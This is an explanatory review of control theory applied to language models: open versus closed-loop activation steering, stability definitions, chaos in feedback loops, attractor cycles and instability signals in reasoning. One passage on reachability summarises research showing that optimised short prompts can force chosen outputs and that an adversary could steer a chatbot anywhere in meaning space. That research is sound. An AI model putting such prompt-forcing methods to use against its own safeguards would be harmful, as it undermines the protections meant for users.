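# Stability and generalisation of language models under feedback control

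## What is feedback control of a language model, and when is the loop really closed?

Feedback control means measuring what a system does, comparing the measurement with a target and using the difference to correct the system. Heating systems, autopilots and chemical plants depend on it. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, credit Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who formalised cybernetics in 1948, with identifying feedback as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems. They also report that control theory and large language models have been converging faster since 2023.

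A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its output can go wrong for reasons its developers never anticipated, such as an odd prompt, a very long conversation or an unlucky word early in an answer. Researchers who apply control theory to these models want to detect and correct these errors while the model runs.

### From a thermostat to a language model

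A thermostat has all the parts of a feedback loop. The room's temperature is the *state*, the number (in general, the set of numbers) that determines what the system does next. The owner picks a *setpoint*, say 20 °C, and a thermometer is the *sensor*. The *controller* is the rule that turns the error, setpoint minus reading, into a correction. Its *gain* is how strongly it responds to a given error, so a heater that delivers 500 watts for each degree below the setpoint has a higher gain than one that delivers 100. An open window is a *disturbance*, an influence on the state that doesn't come from the controller.

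A timer could replace the thermostat and run the heater for two hours every morning. If the owner chose those two hours carefully from last winter's records, the room will be comfortable on an ordinary morning, but the timer won't adjust the heating when a window is open. Engineers call the timer *open loop* and the thermostat *closed loop*.

To carry this over to a language model one needs a rough picture of how the model works. It cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the *activations*, and a stack of *layers* updates that list one layer after another. From the last layer's output the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The control vocabulary fits this machinery in more than one way:

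| | Thermostat | Correcting activations | Correcting drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | room temperature | a layer's activations | the text so far |
| Setpoint | 20 °C | a target strength for some feature, such as toxicity | a target score or word count |
| Sensor | thermometer | a calculation on the activations | a classifier or a word counter |
| Controller | rule that sets the heater | rule that computes what to add to the activations | rule that writes the next prompt |
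| Gain | watts per degree of error | share of the measured error removed | how far the next draft moves for a given reported error |
| Disturbance | open window | an unusual prompt | an unexpected user message |

Whether an input counts as a disturbance depends on whose target is being considered. *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, an essay for people who build software around these models, gives unpredictable user input as its example of a disturbance. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) treat the human user as the controller. Both views are right, because a user who wants a chatbot to be rude is controlling it, while the same messages are a disturbance for the company that wants it to be polite.

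### Three places where a loop can run

The shortest loop runs from layer to layer within one *forward pass*, the single trip through all the layers that produces one token. A sensor reads the activations at some layer, the controller adds a correction, and the next layer computes its output from the corrected numbers. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write the step as

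$$z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the activation at layer $k$, $\phi_k$ is whatever that layer computes and $u_k$ is the correction. Layers play the part that seconds play in the heating of a room. The whole episode is over before a single new word appears.

A second loop runs from token to token. It exists even without a controller, because each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. Soatto and colleagues treat the most recent text, up to the model's maximum input length, as the state. This window moves forward one token at each step, and its newest entry is the model's own output, with some randomness from sampling. The loop has no setpoint and no error signal, so nothing pulls the text back toward a target. An unlucky word stays in the window and influences the words after it.

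A feedback controller measures a quantity at each step and acts on the difference between that quantity and a target. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Earlier work held the activations of chosen neurons at a constant value. According to the paper, this often disrupted the robot's task because a constant doesn't adjust to what is happening around the robot. The paper's method instead computes an error $e^t = c^* - c^t$ at every time step $t$, where $c^t$ is the current value of a concept and $c^*$ is the desired value. When steering height, for example, the target is twice the starting height.

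The slowest loop runs from draft to draft, or from one turn of a conversation to the next. A complete text is scored, and the error is returned to the model in words. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a loop in *GenCtrl*. They asked three small models, of three to four billion parameters, to write a story with a given formality between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored each story. When the score missed the target, they used a template to tell the model whether the story was too formal or too informal, and to give it both the requested and measured scores.

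Over five turns, the stories overshot the target formality, often badly. With only the instruction, none of the three models could cover the whole range of formality, which meant getting within 0.1 of each target from at least 90% of conversation openings. Two of them could when the first request included five worked examples. The examples helped those two models more than feedback did, but feedback helped the third more. Larger models from one of the families did better, but at 14 billion parameters the average miss was still about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for stories of random formality.

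An engineer who saw a room's temperature overshoot like that would turn down the gain, but this loop has no gain setting. Although the template states the error accurately, how far the next story moves in response is a by-product of the model's training.

Loops can also be nested. For example, the layer-to-layer controller of Skifstad and colleagues can run again in every forward pass, so it also acts on each new token.

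### Steering vectors

Controllers that work on activations mostly rely on *activation steering*, which modifies a model's activations while it runs but not its trained weights. The usual method is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones, record the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract one set's average activation from the other's. This gives a *difference-in-means* steering vector, which points roughly from one kind of text to the other. The prompts used to compute the vector, together with any used to choose setpoints and gains, are the *calibration data*.

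Scaled to length 1, this vector $v$ can also act as a sensor. The dot product $v^\top z$ gives the *feature strength*, which is how far the activation $z$ extends in the direction of $v$. For a target strength $\beta^*$, the error is $\beta^* - v^\top z$. Skifstad and colleagues prove that adding $v$ multiplied by this error is the smallest change to the activation that achieves the target strength. The measurement assumes that different features lie along nearly perpendicular directions. This holds only approximately, so other features also affect the measurement. Skifstad and colleagues accept this because the approximation worked well enough in their experiments.

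So one direction $v$, computed once from the calibration data, often determines both which way to push and what the sensor measures. A poor choice of $v$ then makes both the steering and the measurement worse.

### The test for a closed loop

The literature on steering uses "feedback", "adaptive" and "closed loop" loosely, so these labels don't reliably show whether a loop is closed. The loop is closed if the correction depends on the error measured on the current input. A correction fixed beforehand leaves the loop open, however much data and mathematics went into choosing it.

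The simplest form of steering adds the same multiple of the same vector every time, $z' = z + \alpha v$, so it is open loop, like a heater on a timer. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a version in which the strength $\alpha$ decays as the model produces more tokens. The decay depends only on the token count, so two prompts with very different errors receive the same schedule. The method also rescales each steered activation to its original length, which does use the present input, but it is still open loop because a length is not an error against a target.

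*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method called Steer-to-Target-Projection, which measures each token's position along the steering direction and adds a correction proportional to its shortfall from a target. The loop is closed because the correction depends on the measurement, but it is one-sided because tokens already above the target get no correction. The controller of Skifstad and colleagues is also closed-loop, since its correction is the error measured at the current layer, multiplied by a gain and a direction worked out in advance.

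A method's name does not always show whether it uses feedback. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes *directional ablation*, which removes an activation's component along the steering vector. The amount removed depends on the amount measured, so the method behaves like a feedback controller with a setpoint of zero and a gain of 1, though hardly anyone would call it one. The paper's own method, PID steering, borrows a classical industrial controller but computes the error as an average over training prompts, so Skifstad and colleagues class it as effectively open loop.

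Nosrati and colleagues describe training with human feedback as a control loop in which people's ratings are the signal and the training algorithm is the controller. This is a fair description of training, but the weights stay fixed once training ends, so rating the current answer does not change them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unwanted feature has an average strength of 2 across the calibration inputs and the target is 0. An open-loop controller subtracts 2 from the feature's strength on every input. A closed-loop controller measures the strength on each input and removes 90% of the error. If a new input has a strength of 6, the open-loop controller leaves 4, while the closed-loop controller removes 5.4 and leaves 0.6.

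| Input | Left after subtracting 2 | Left after removing 90% of the measured error |
|---|---|---|
| strength 2, the calibration average | 0 | 0.2 |
| strength 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| strength 0, nothing to correct | −2 | 0 |
| strength 6, but the sensor reads 2 | 4 | 4.2 |

On the average calibration input, the fixed correction does better because it removes the error exactly, while the feedback rule always leaves a tenth of it. This advantage holds only for strengths between about 1.8 and 2.2. Outside that range feedback does better, and the difference grows as the input gets further from the average. The third row matters in practice because a fixed correction also disturbs inputs that needed no correction.

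In the last row, the unwanted feature appears in the new input in a form that the sensor mostly misses, so a true value of 6 reads as 2. The feedback rule removes 1.8 and does slightly worse than the timer. The sensor then shows an error of only 0.2, although the true error is 4.2.

A single measurement followed by a single correction is arguably not a closed loop, because nothing checks whether the correction worked. Later layers can rebuild a feature that an earlier correction removed, and detecting this requires a second measurement at a later layer. A controller that measures and corrects at every layer can detect it, because each measurement includes the effects of earlier corrections.

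### Reachability, and where the framing came from

Soatto and colleagues published their paper in May 2023, a few months after reports that users had talked a popular chatbot into spooky and outrageous replies. They asked whether someone could, by choosing prompts, bring a model to any state at all. Control theory has two established terms for this. An output is *reachable* from a given starting state if some sequence of inputs leads there. A system is *controllable* if the outputs of interest are reachable from every starting state. (Definitions vary a little. Soatto and colleagues ask that for every meaningful sentence there be some starting prompt that produces it almost surely, in finitely many steps.)

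Soatto and colleagues concluded that a well-trained chatbot is controllable within the space of meanings. This implies that a skilled adversary could steer it anywhere in that space, and also that a designer could build in safeguards that steer it away from bad regions. The result is theoretical and rests on a postulate about how models map meanings to meanings, which they call the most fragile element of their analysis. They left open whether a loop closed around meanings would be stable, that is, whether small disturbances would stay small. They also restricted the result to "meaningful" text, the sort a person might have posted on the internet, and wrote that one can no longer predict what the model will reach if it is given gibberish.

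Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) dropped that restriction in *What's the Magic Word?* and ran experiments. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for what comes next. When the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the text, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time on all three models tested. For the 75 tokens each model rated most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. For tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, it succeeded 46% of the time on the only model for which the main results include this figure. Some of the least likely tokens became the top prediction with a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

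These percentages are lower bounds, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a condition under which, for a single attention layer, no prompt of a given length can produce a desired output. The experiments used old models (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b) and considered one token at a time, so the percentages should not be applied to a current model writing a page of text.

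Reachability means that a prompt exists that will produce the target output. A controller needs this, just as a thermostat needs a heater powerful enough to bring the room to 20 °C, but it also needs a way to find the prompt. Bhargava and colleagues found their prompts by running an optimisation for each passage and each target token. A controller has to reach the target by applying a rule to a measured error, on inputs nobody has searched beforehand. In the case of the overshooting stories, Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that prompts for the extreme formality scores existed, but reporting the error still did not reliably bring the models to those scores.

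### The case for feedback

Feedback appeals to people who want reliable models because it does not require a list of everything that might go wrong. A thermostat's designer does not have to predict that someone will open a window, as long as the thermometer registers the cold and the heater can make up the lost heat. Nor does the designer need an accurate model of the room. A crude rule is often enough, because the next measurement shows whatever the last correction got wrong. Open-loop design has to get things right in advance, which seems hard to do for a system as complicated as a language model, given that the public can type anything into it.

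Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, turns this into a programme for AI safety. One gap he lists in current methods is that models misbehave on inputs unlike those they were trained or tested on. He proposes robust control theory as a remedy because it aims at good performance even when the inputs are unforeseen and the description of the system is incomplete. This is a position paper, and its worked example is a toy training process in which the behaviour of interest is a linear function of the model's weights plus random noise. Perrier also states that the guarantees hold only for *bounded* uncertainty. Someone has to specify how large the disturbances can get and how wrong the description of the system can be, and it isn't obvious how to find those bounds for a language model meeting a new kind of input.

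I find no flaw in the thermostat argument as far as it goes.

Feedback control assumes that the sensor stays accurate when conditions change and that the actuator has the intended effect. In a language model, the sensor and actuator usually both come from the calibration data, and there is evidence against the second assumption. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the standard fixed steering vector shifts behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. It attributes much of this to a small component of the vector, 1 to 5% of its squared length, along which tiny changes cause large and erratic swings in behaviour. Steering along such directions alone reversed the intended effect in 53 to 100% of cases, depending on the condition, and removing them improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested. These experiments used fixed steering, but a closed loop that steers along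 a direction with the wrong effect will push hardest where it measures the largest error.

Statistical guarantees do not remove the difficulty either. Those that Cheng and colleagues prove need no assumptions about a model's internals, but they hold only for the distribution of inputs, the sensor and the starting prompts that the experimenter chose. Feedback can cancel an unforeseen disturbance, provided the sensor detects it and the correction acts in the right direction. A controller that meets these two conditions on the inputs it was designed for may not meet them on others.

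## What does it mean for a model's output trajectory to be stable?

A controller can measure an error accurately, correct it in the right direction and still make it worse by correcting too much. It overshoots the target, then overshoots by even more when it corrects back. Engineers therefore check whether a loop is *stable* before they ask how well it performs. Roughly, a loop is stable if small disturbances lead to small deviations. The exact definitions apply to a *trajectory*, the sequence of states that a system passes through. Mathematicians developed these definitions for systems like pendulums and planets, and they don't fit text well in several ways.

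### Four definitions

If $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and the rule $f$ produces the next state, then $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$. A state $x^*$ with $f(x^*) = x^*$ is a *fixed point*, because a system that starts there stays there. In a good control loop, the fixed point lies at or close to the setpoint. The distance between two states $x$ and $y$ is $|x - y|$.

A fixed point is *Lyapunov stable* if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that

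$$|x_0 - x^*| < \delta \;\Longrightarrow\; |x_t - x^*| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

A fixed point is Lyapunov stable if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, a system that starts close enough to the point always stays within $\varepsilon$ of it. The system doesn't have to return to the point. For example, a marble moved by a millimetre on a flat table stays a millimetre away, and its old position still counts as Lyapunov stable.

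*Asymptotic stability* adds the return. The fixed point must be Lyapunov stable, and there must be some distance $r > 0$ such that

$$|x_0 - x^*| < r \;\Longrightarrow\; \lim_{t \to \infty} |x_t - x^*| = 0.$$

A marble in a bowl behaves this way, since friction brings it to rest at the bottom. The set of starting points from which the system ends up at $x^*$ is called the *basin of attraction*. The definition guarantees nothing about trajectories that start outside this set.

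Both definitions consider a single push at the start, whereas a model in public use receives a new push with every message. Let $w_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, so that $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, w_t)$. The system is *input-to-state stable* if

$$|x_t - x^*| \le \beta(|x_0 - x^*|, t) + \gamma\Big(\max_{s<t} |w_s|\Big),$$

where $\beta$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, and $\gamma$ is zero without disturbances and rises with their size. The effect of the starting point dies out, and the largest disturbance so far limits the deviation that remains.

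*Contraction* compares two trajectories with each other and needs no target. The rule $f$ is a contraction if some constant $c < 1$ satisfies

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le c\,|x - y| \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

Any two trajectories then approach each other, with $|x_t - y_t| \le c^t |x_0 - y_0|$. This can be undesirable for a language model. If the state includes the user's question, contraction leads questions about France and Spain to the same answer. A designer would want errors such as excess toxicity to contract without losing the subject of the conversation.

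### A loop with one number

All four definitions become easy to check when the state is a single number. Let $e(t)$ be the error at step $t$. The controller applies a correction of size $k\,e(t)$, where $k$ is the gain, and each unit of correction reduces the error by $b$, which measures how strongly the system responds. A disturbance adds $w$. The next error is

$$e(t+1) = e(t) - bk\,e(t) + w = (1 - bk)\,e(t) + w.$$

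Without a disturbance, each step multiplies the error by $1 - bk$, so after $t$ steps it is $(1-bk)^t e(0)$. This shrinks to zero only if $1 - bk$ lies between −1 and 1, which means that $bk$ must lie between 0 and 2. Starting from an error of 10:

| $bk$ | Multiplier | First errors | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75 | grows, because the correction points the wrong way |
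| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | settles smoothly |
| 1 | 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | settles in one step |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | overshoots, but settles |
| 2 | −1 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | swings for ever |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 | swings ever wider |

Overshoot alone therefore does not prove instability. Cheng and colleagues steered stories towards a target formality and the stories overshot it, but a loop with $bk = 1.5$ would also overshoot and still settle.

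A constant disturbance leaves a permanent error. At the resting point $e(t+1) = e(t) = e^*$, so $e^* = (1-bk)e^* + w$, which gives

$$e^* = \frac{w}{bk}.$$

With $w = 1$ and $bk = 0.5$, the loop comes to rest 2 units from its target. The controller needs a nonzero error in order to push at all, and it stops where its push exactly balances the disturbance. A higher gain makes this error smaller but leaves less room before the loop becomes unstable. (Classical controllers remove the constant error by also responding to the accumulated past error, which changes the stability condition. The section on PID steering deals with that version.)

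If the disturbance varies but never exceeds $W$ in size, then for $bk$ between 0 and 2

$$|e(t)| \le |1-bk|^t\,|e(0)| + \frac{W}{1 - |1-bk|},$$

so the loop is input-to-state stable. At $bk = 1.5$ a constant disturbance of 1 leaves an error of only 0.67, but one that alternates between 1 and −1 can drive the error to 2.

An engineer can choose $k$, but $b$ depends on how the language model responds, which can differ between inputs. Suppose that $b = 1$ on the calibration data and the engineer picks $k = 1$. The loop stays stable on a new input as long as $b$ remains between 0 and 2. Halving the gain raises the upper limit to 4 but doubles the permanent error. If $b$ is negative, no positive gain makes the loop stable. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* reports reversed steering effects, in which $b$ is negative.

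A layer's activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the multiplier $1 - bk$ becomes a matrix. Near a fixed point this is the *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives of each next activation with respect to each current one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) explains that small errors die out if every eigenvalue of that matrix has an absolute value below 1. The same review derives the threshold of 2 for training, where the step size replaces the gain and the curvature of the loss replaces $b$. The eigenvalue test is local, so it doesn't show how large an error can get before the approximation fails.

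### Lyapunov exponents and a chaotic loop

The *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast a tiny difference between two trajectories grows or shrinks, averaged over many steps:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{|\delta_t|}{|\delta_0|},$$

where $\delta_0$ is a vanishingly small initial difference and $\delta_t$ is the difference after $t$ steps. For the one-number loop $\lambda = \ln|1 - bk|$, which is negative exactly when the loop settles. A system is *chaotic* if its exponent is positive while its trajectory stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating cycle. The unstable loop in the table has a positive exponent but is not chaotic, since its error simply runs off to infinity.

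Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, measured such exponents in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. Ordinary generation picks one token and feeds back its *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. In Jones's loop the model receives the average embedding of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

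$$x_{t+1} = E^\top \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x_t)/T\big).$$

Here $E$ is the table of embeddings, $z$ holds the model's raw score for each token, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The *temperature* $T$ sets how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. Some recent inference methods feed back averages of this kind. Jones also kept the prompt fixed and replaced the fed-back vector at each step, so the text never grew longer. The loop is therefore deterministic and its state is 896 continuous numbers, so the textbook definitions apply directly.

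To estimate an exponent, Jones ran a second copy of the loop at a distance of $10^{-6}$ from the first, reset it to that distance after every step and recorded the average growth in the distance. Jones discarded the first 300 steps of each run and measured the next 300. A run counted as chaotic if the exponent exceeded 0.001 and the state didn't repeat within 32 steps. Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a constant steering vector, whose length ranged from 6.25% to 7.75% of a typical activation's. About 30% of the 262,144 combinations were chaotic by this test. Jones followed 192 of these for 100,000 steps, and 143 never fell into a cycle, but the other 49 had only been slow to settle.

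The steering in this experiment is open loop, but it still affects stability. A fixed vector changes which tokens are likely to come next, and the loop amplifies differences most when several tokens with dissimilar embeddings have similar probabilities. The meaning of the vector seems to matter little. In one scan, a vector for philosophical language made 6.8% of the settings chaotic, while three random vectors of equal length made 7.6%, 8.3% and 12.5% chaotic. Chaos can also occur without steering. Temperature alone produced it in eleven of the fourteen dense models (models that use all their weights for every token) that Jones swept.

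When the loop did settle, the cycle it settled into could depend on the starting state. With the same model, steering vector and temperature, the loop ended up repeating "is it" from one starting state and "The existence" from another, so each cycle has its own basin of attraction.

Jones also proved that the loop is a contraction above a certain temperature. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is useless in practice because the threshold for this model is 2,700 or higher, whereas the highest temperature at which the unsteered sweeps showed chaos was about 1.9. At temperatures in the thousands, nearly every token has almost the same probability, and the loop is stable because it hardly responds to its input.

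When the exponent is positive, tiny rounding errors can grow large enough to change a model's most probable tokens. Jones measured an exponent of 0.359 per step at one setting. At that rate, a difference doubles about every two steps, and a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ reaches 1% in about 90 steps. Such errors arise whenever a graphics processor handles the same request in a different group of requests, because the grouping changes the order in which it adds numbers. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice, changing only the grouping. The most probable tokens differed between runs in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. When the processor used the same matrix shapes both times, the two runs of each loop were identical to the last bit.

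### When the state is text

These definitions are less useful for ordinary text because tokens are discrete. Two different prompts differ by at least one token, so if distance is the number of differing tokens, one can choose $\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and the only prompt within that distance is the prompt itself. A model that always picks the most probable token will answer that prompt the same way every time. Every such model is therefore Lyapunov stable, even if it is not robust to small changes in the prompt. A useful definition has to fix the size of the change, for example by measuring how much an answer changes when one word of the prompt does.

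Researchers can avoid the problem at the input by slightly changing the prompt's embeddings instead of its words. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, did this with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They added random changes with a length between 0.00025 and 0.0005 to the embeddings. The model then generated its chain of thought, the reasoning before an answer, always choosing the most probable token. They compared the runs using several measures, including the angle between activations and the similarity of whole stretches of the trajectory.

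In roughly 90% of the pairs, both runs first produced identical tokens. During this stretch they differed only in their activations, and that difference could even shrink, so the measured exponent was negative. At some point the difference changed one token. The two runs were then continuing different texts and diverged quickly. Exponential curves fitted this pattern poorly, and Jaca and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of a single exponent. They recommend counting the tokens until two runs first differ.

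They still describe the model as showing the hallmarks of chaos. The divergence data can't support that claim, because any system that rounds its state to the nearest symbol will show a long agreement followed by a jump when the state lies near a boundary. They do establish that one small model is sensitive to tiny changes. They also show how the change travels, by limiting how far back the model could look. With very short windows, the runs diverged almost immediately. With medium windows, they never diverged, because the altered prompt dropped out of view before it had changed the model's choice of token. With longer windows, the runs diverged again, but later.

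Generation also ends, which is a problem for definitions that refer to all future times or to a limit. The forward pass is even shorter, at between 6 and about 100 layers according to Farid, who argues that concepts such as attractors and Lyapunov exponents need finite-time versions there. Another problem is that the context keeps growing as text is generated, so it never returns to an earlier state, even when its most recent tokens repeat earlier ones.

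Stability also depends on how distance is measured, because two runs can produce similar text even when their activations are far apart. In Jones's test of request grouping, 190 of the 192 chaotic loops separated by more than 1% in their internal state, but the most probable tokens differed in only 173 during the last 500 steps. In at least 17 loops, the state diverged while the visible text agreed. Runs can also produce the same text with different token probabilities. If a word has a probability of 99% in one run and 51% in another, a model that always takes the most probable word will write it in both.

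Whether a trajectory looks stable can also depend on whether we measure wording or meaning. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds in total. They used 1,000 English sentences and eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and models of up to 72 billion parameters. The wording tended to alternate between two forms, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. A distance based on wording shows this two-step cycle, but a distance based on meaning should show almost no movement, since every paraphrase is supposed to mean the same thing.

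Wang and colleagues scored the cycle by comparing each paraphrase with the one from two rounds earlier. They measured the share of characters that must be edited to turn one text into the other, averaged it over all rounds and subtracted the average from 1. A score of 1 means exact repetition every two rounds. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The cycle persisted when they picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and also when they alternated between four models, so the attractor is stable in a fairly strong sense.

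Two details weaken the result slightly. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the evidence for alternation comes from comparing all pairs of rounds, where the odd and even rounds form separate clusters. The researchers also generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable, which discards unusual wordings and favours convergence. They found similar scores on other tasks that a model can undo, from 0.65 for making informal text formal to 0.87 for translating back and forth. Some of the alternation in the translation task is built in, because every second text is in the same language.

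### Stability for random outputs

Most chatbots sample their tokens at random, so two runs from the same prompt differ without any disturbance. Comparing single answers then mixes up the effect of a changed prompt with the luck of the draw. The remedy is to treat the distribution of possible answers as the output. Let $P_x$ be the distribution of complete answers to prompt $x$. The *total variation distance* between two such distributions is

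$$d_{TV}(P_x, P_{x'}) = \max_A |P_x(A) - P_{x'}(A)|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all sets of answers. One can then call the model stable at tolerance $\varepsilon$ if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every pair of prompts that differ by no more than some stated amount. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, no event changes its probability by more than two percentage points, whether the event is a rude answer, a wrong answer or anything else.

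This is very strict, because a harmless change of wording counts as much as a harmful one. A controller that regulates toxicity needs less. If $s(y)$ is the toxicity score of answer $y$, it is enough that

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[s(Y_x)] - \mathbb{E}[s(Y_{x'})]\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $Y_x$ is a random answer to $x$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many answers. An average can hide rare disasters, so the probability that $s$ exceeds a limit is often the better quantity to compare.

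Small differences between token probabilities add up over a long answer. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over whole texts, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. The total variation distance between them is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If a changed prompt causes a divergence of 0.001 per token, this bound is about 0.02 after one token and 0.71 after a thousand. So a model that is nearly unaffected at each step can still give very different long answers, although the bound doesn't prove that it will.

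Randomness also makes attractors temporary, so whether one counts as stable depends on how long the output is observed. A model that always takes the most probable token can repeat a phrase until it reaches its length limit, while one that samples will eventually pick another token. Farid measured this escape in GPT-2 and found that its probability falls roughly as $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in score between the repeated token and its best competitor and $T$ is the temperature. If the gap stayed at 5, the chance of escape per cycle would be about 0.7% at a temperature of 1 and about 0.005% at 0.5. Over a thousand cycles, the model would almost certainly escape at the higher temperature but would have only about a 4% chance at the lower one. In practice, the gap widens as the phrase repeats and then levels off.

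Much of this has not been studied. Farid reviewed about 200 papers and tabulated fifteen concepts from nonlinear dynamics, marking whether each has been proved, measured or only conjectured for text generation. Repetition loops and the divergence of nearby runs are marked as measured. Basins of attraction, meaning the sets of prompts that lead into a loop, are still a conjecture, and so is the idea that a long coherent stretch is a temporary state that eventually gives way to drift (see the section on long conversations). Farid found no studies of four of the concepts in text generation. The table omits input-to-state stability, which best fits a model that keeps receiving new messages.

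### Stable and wrong

The definitions do not require the fixed point to be desirable. The loop that repeats "is it" in Jones's experiment is strongly stable, with an exponent of −1.19 in one run, but worthless as text. Stability can also keep a model from finding an answer. Farid tested Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, with a fixed limit on the length of its reasoning. Accuracy peaked at a temperature of 0.6, and at lower temperatures the model repeated the same step until it ran out of tokens.

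Jones tested directly whether chaos is linked to errors. On 4,000 multiplications of two-digit numbers, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts for which its continuous loop was chaotic. After Jones controlled for the difficulty of the problems, the difference was only 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 1.7. Harder problems seem to have made the model both less certain and less accurate. However, the answers came from ordinary sampling, while chaos was measured in the continuous loop, so the null result is less surprising than it may look.

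*Stability as a Liability* (Meng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that stable training itself ruins a model's output. Training is stable in this sense when the weights stay bounded, the gradients shrink to zero and the loss is smooth. According to the paper's theorem, such training leads to *mode collapse*, in which a model produces only a few of the outputs it should be able to produce.

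The theorem states that the trained model puts nearly all its probability on some small set of texts, and in the proof that set is the entire training data. A model that reproduced every training text exactly as often as it occurs would satisfy the theorem without losing any modes, so the theorem doesn't show that the model loses modes. Such a model would have memorised its training data, which is also a fault, but a different one.

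Meng and colleagues also write that training carries no penalty for concentrating on part of the data, because it minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model. The opposite is true. Take two training texts that are equally common. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of zero. One that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a divergence of

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61,$$

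and as the smaller probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit. The proof has other faults too. It treats the loss as a convex function of the weights, which for a neural network it is not, and it uses an inequality for smooth convex functions the wrong way round.

Their experiments added a feedback mechanism to training and measured the share of high-frequency words in the output. The share was 22% to 28% without feedback, 56% to 68% at a feedback strength of 0.05, and 100% at 0.2 in every model they tried. This is good evidence that their particular mechanism damages the output. But they report that the loss converged smoothly at every strength, including zero, so ordinary stable training didn't cause the collapse into high-frequency words.

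A better reason to distrust stability comes from Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, who studied answers instead of training. A model that has started on a wrong line of reasoning has to abandon it, and that involves a sudden change. At each step they computed

$$I_t = D_t + H_t,$$

where $D_t$ measures how much the token probabilities have changed since the previous step and $H_t$ is their entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible. The highest value of $I_t$ in an answer is its peak instability. On 300 GSM8K problems a higher peak went with more wrong answers. If one picks a wrong and a right answer at random, the wrong one had the higher peak 66% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and the sampling.

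The timing of the peak also mattered. In 100 answers from a model with one billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 46% were correct when the peak came in the first quarter of the answer, compared with 14% when it came in the second half. They call the early kind *corrective* instability, since the model can still recover, and the late kind *destructive*. The late group held only 14 answers, of which about two were correct, so the 14% figure is very uncertain. Earlier peaks still went with higher accuracy when they searched for the peak only within an early window of fixed length, which answers the objection that a late peak leaves no time to recover.

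It is also doubtful how much of this is instability as defined above, since $I_t$ follows a single run and doesn't compare two nearby ones. Without the entropy term, the signal was hardly better than guessing, at 52%. The researchers suspect this is because they recorded only the 50 most probable tokens, but the simpler explanation is that most of the signal's predictive power came from uncertainty. They make no causal claim, and they describe failures in which the model is wrong but shows no sign of instability. On ReClor, a test of logical reasoning where such failures dominated, the more unstable answers were more often correct.

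Holding the output steady is therefore the wrong goal for a controller if the model still has a mistake to correct. Farid built three controllers that acted on repetition in GPT-2, one of which adjusted the temperature by feedback. All of them removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. According to Farid, the repeated phrase stays in the context and continues to make repetition likely, while the controllers change only the amount of randomness.

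## How can one measure whether a controlled model generalises?

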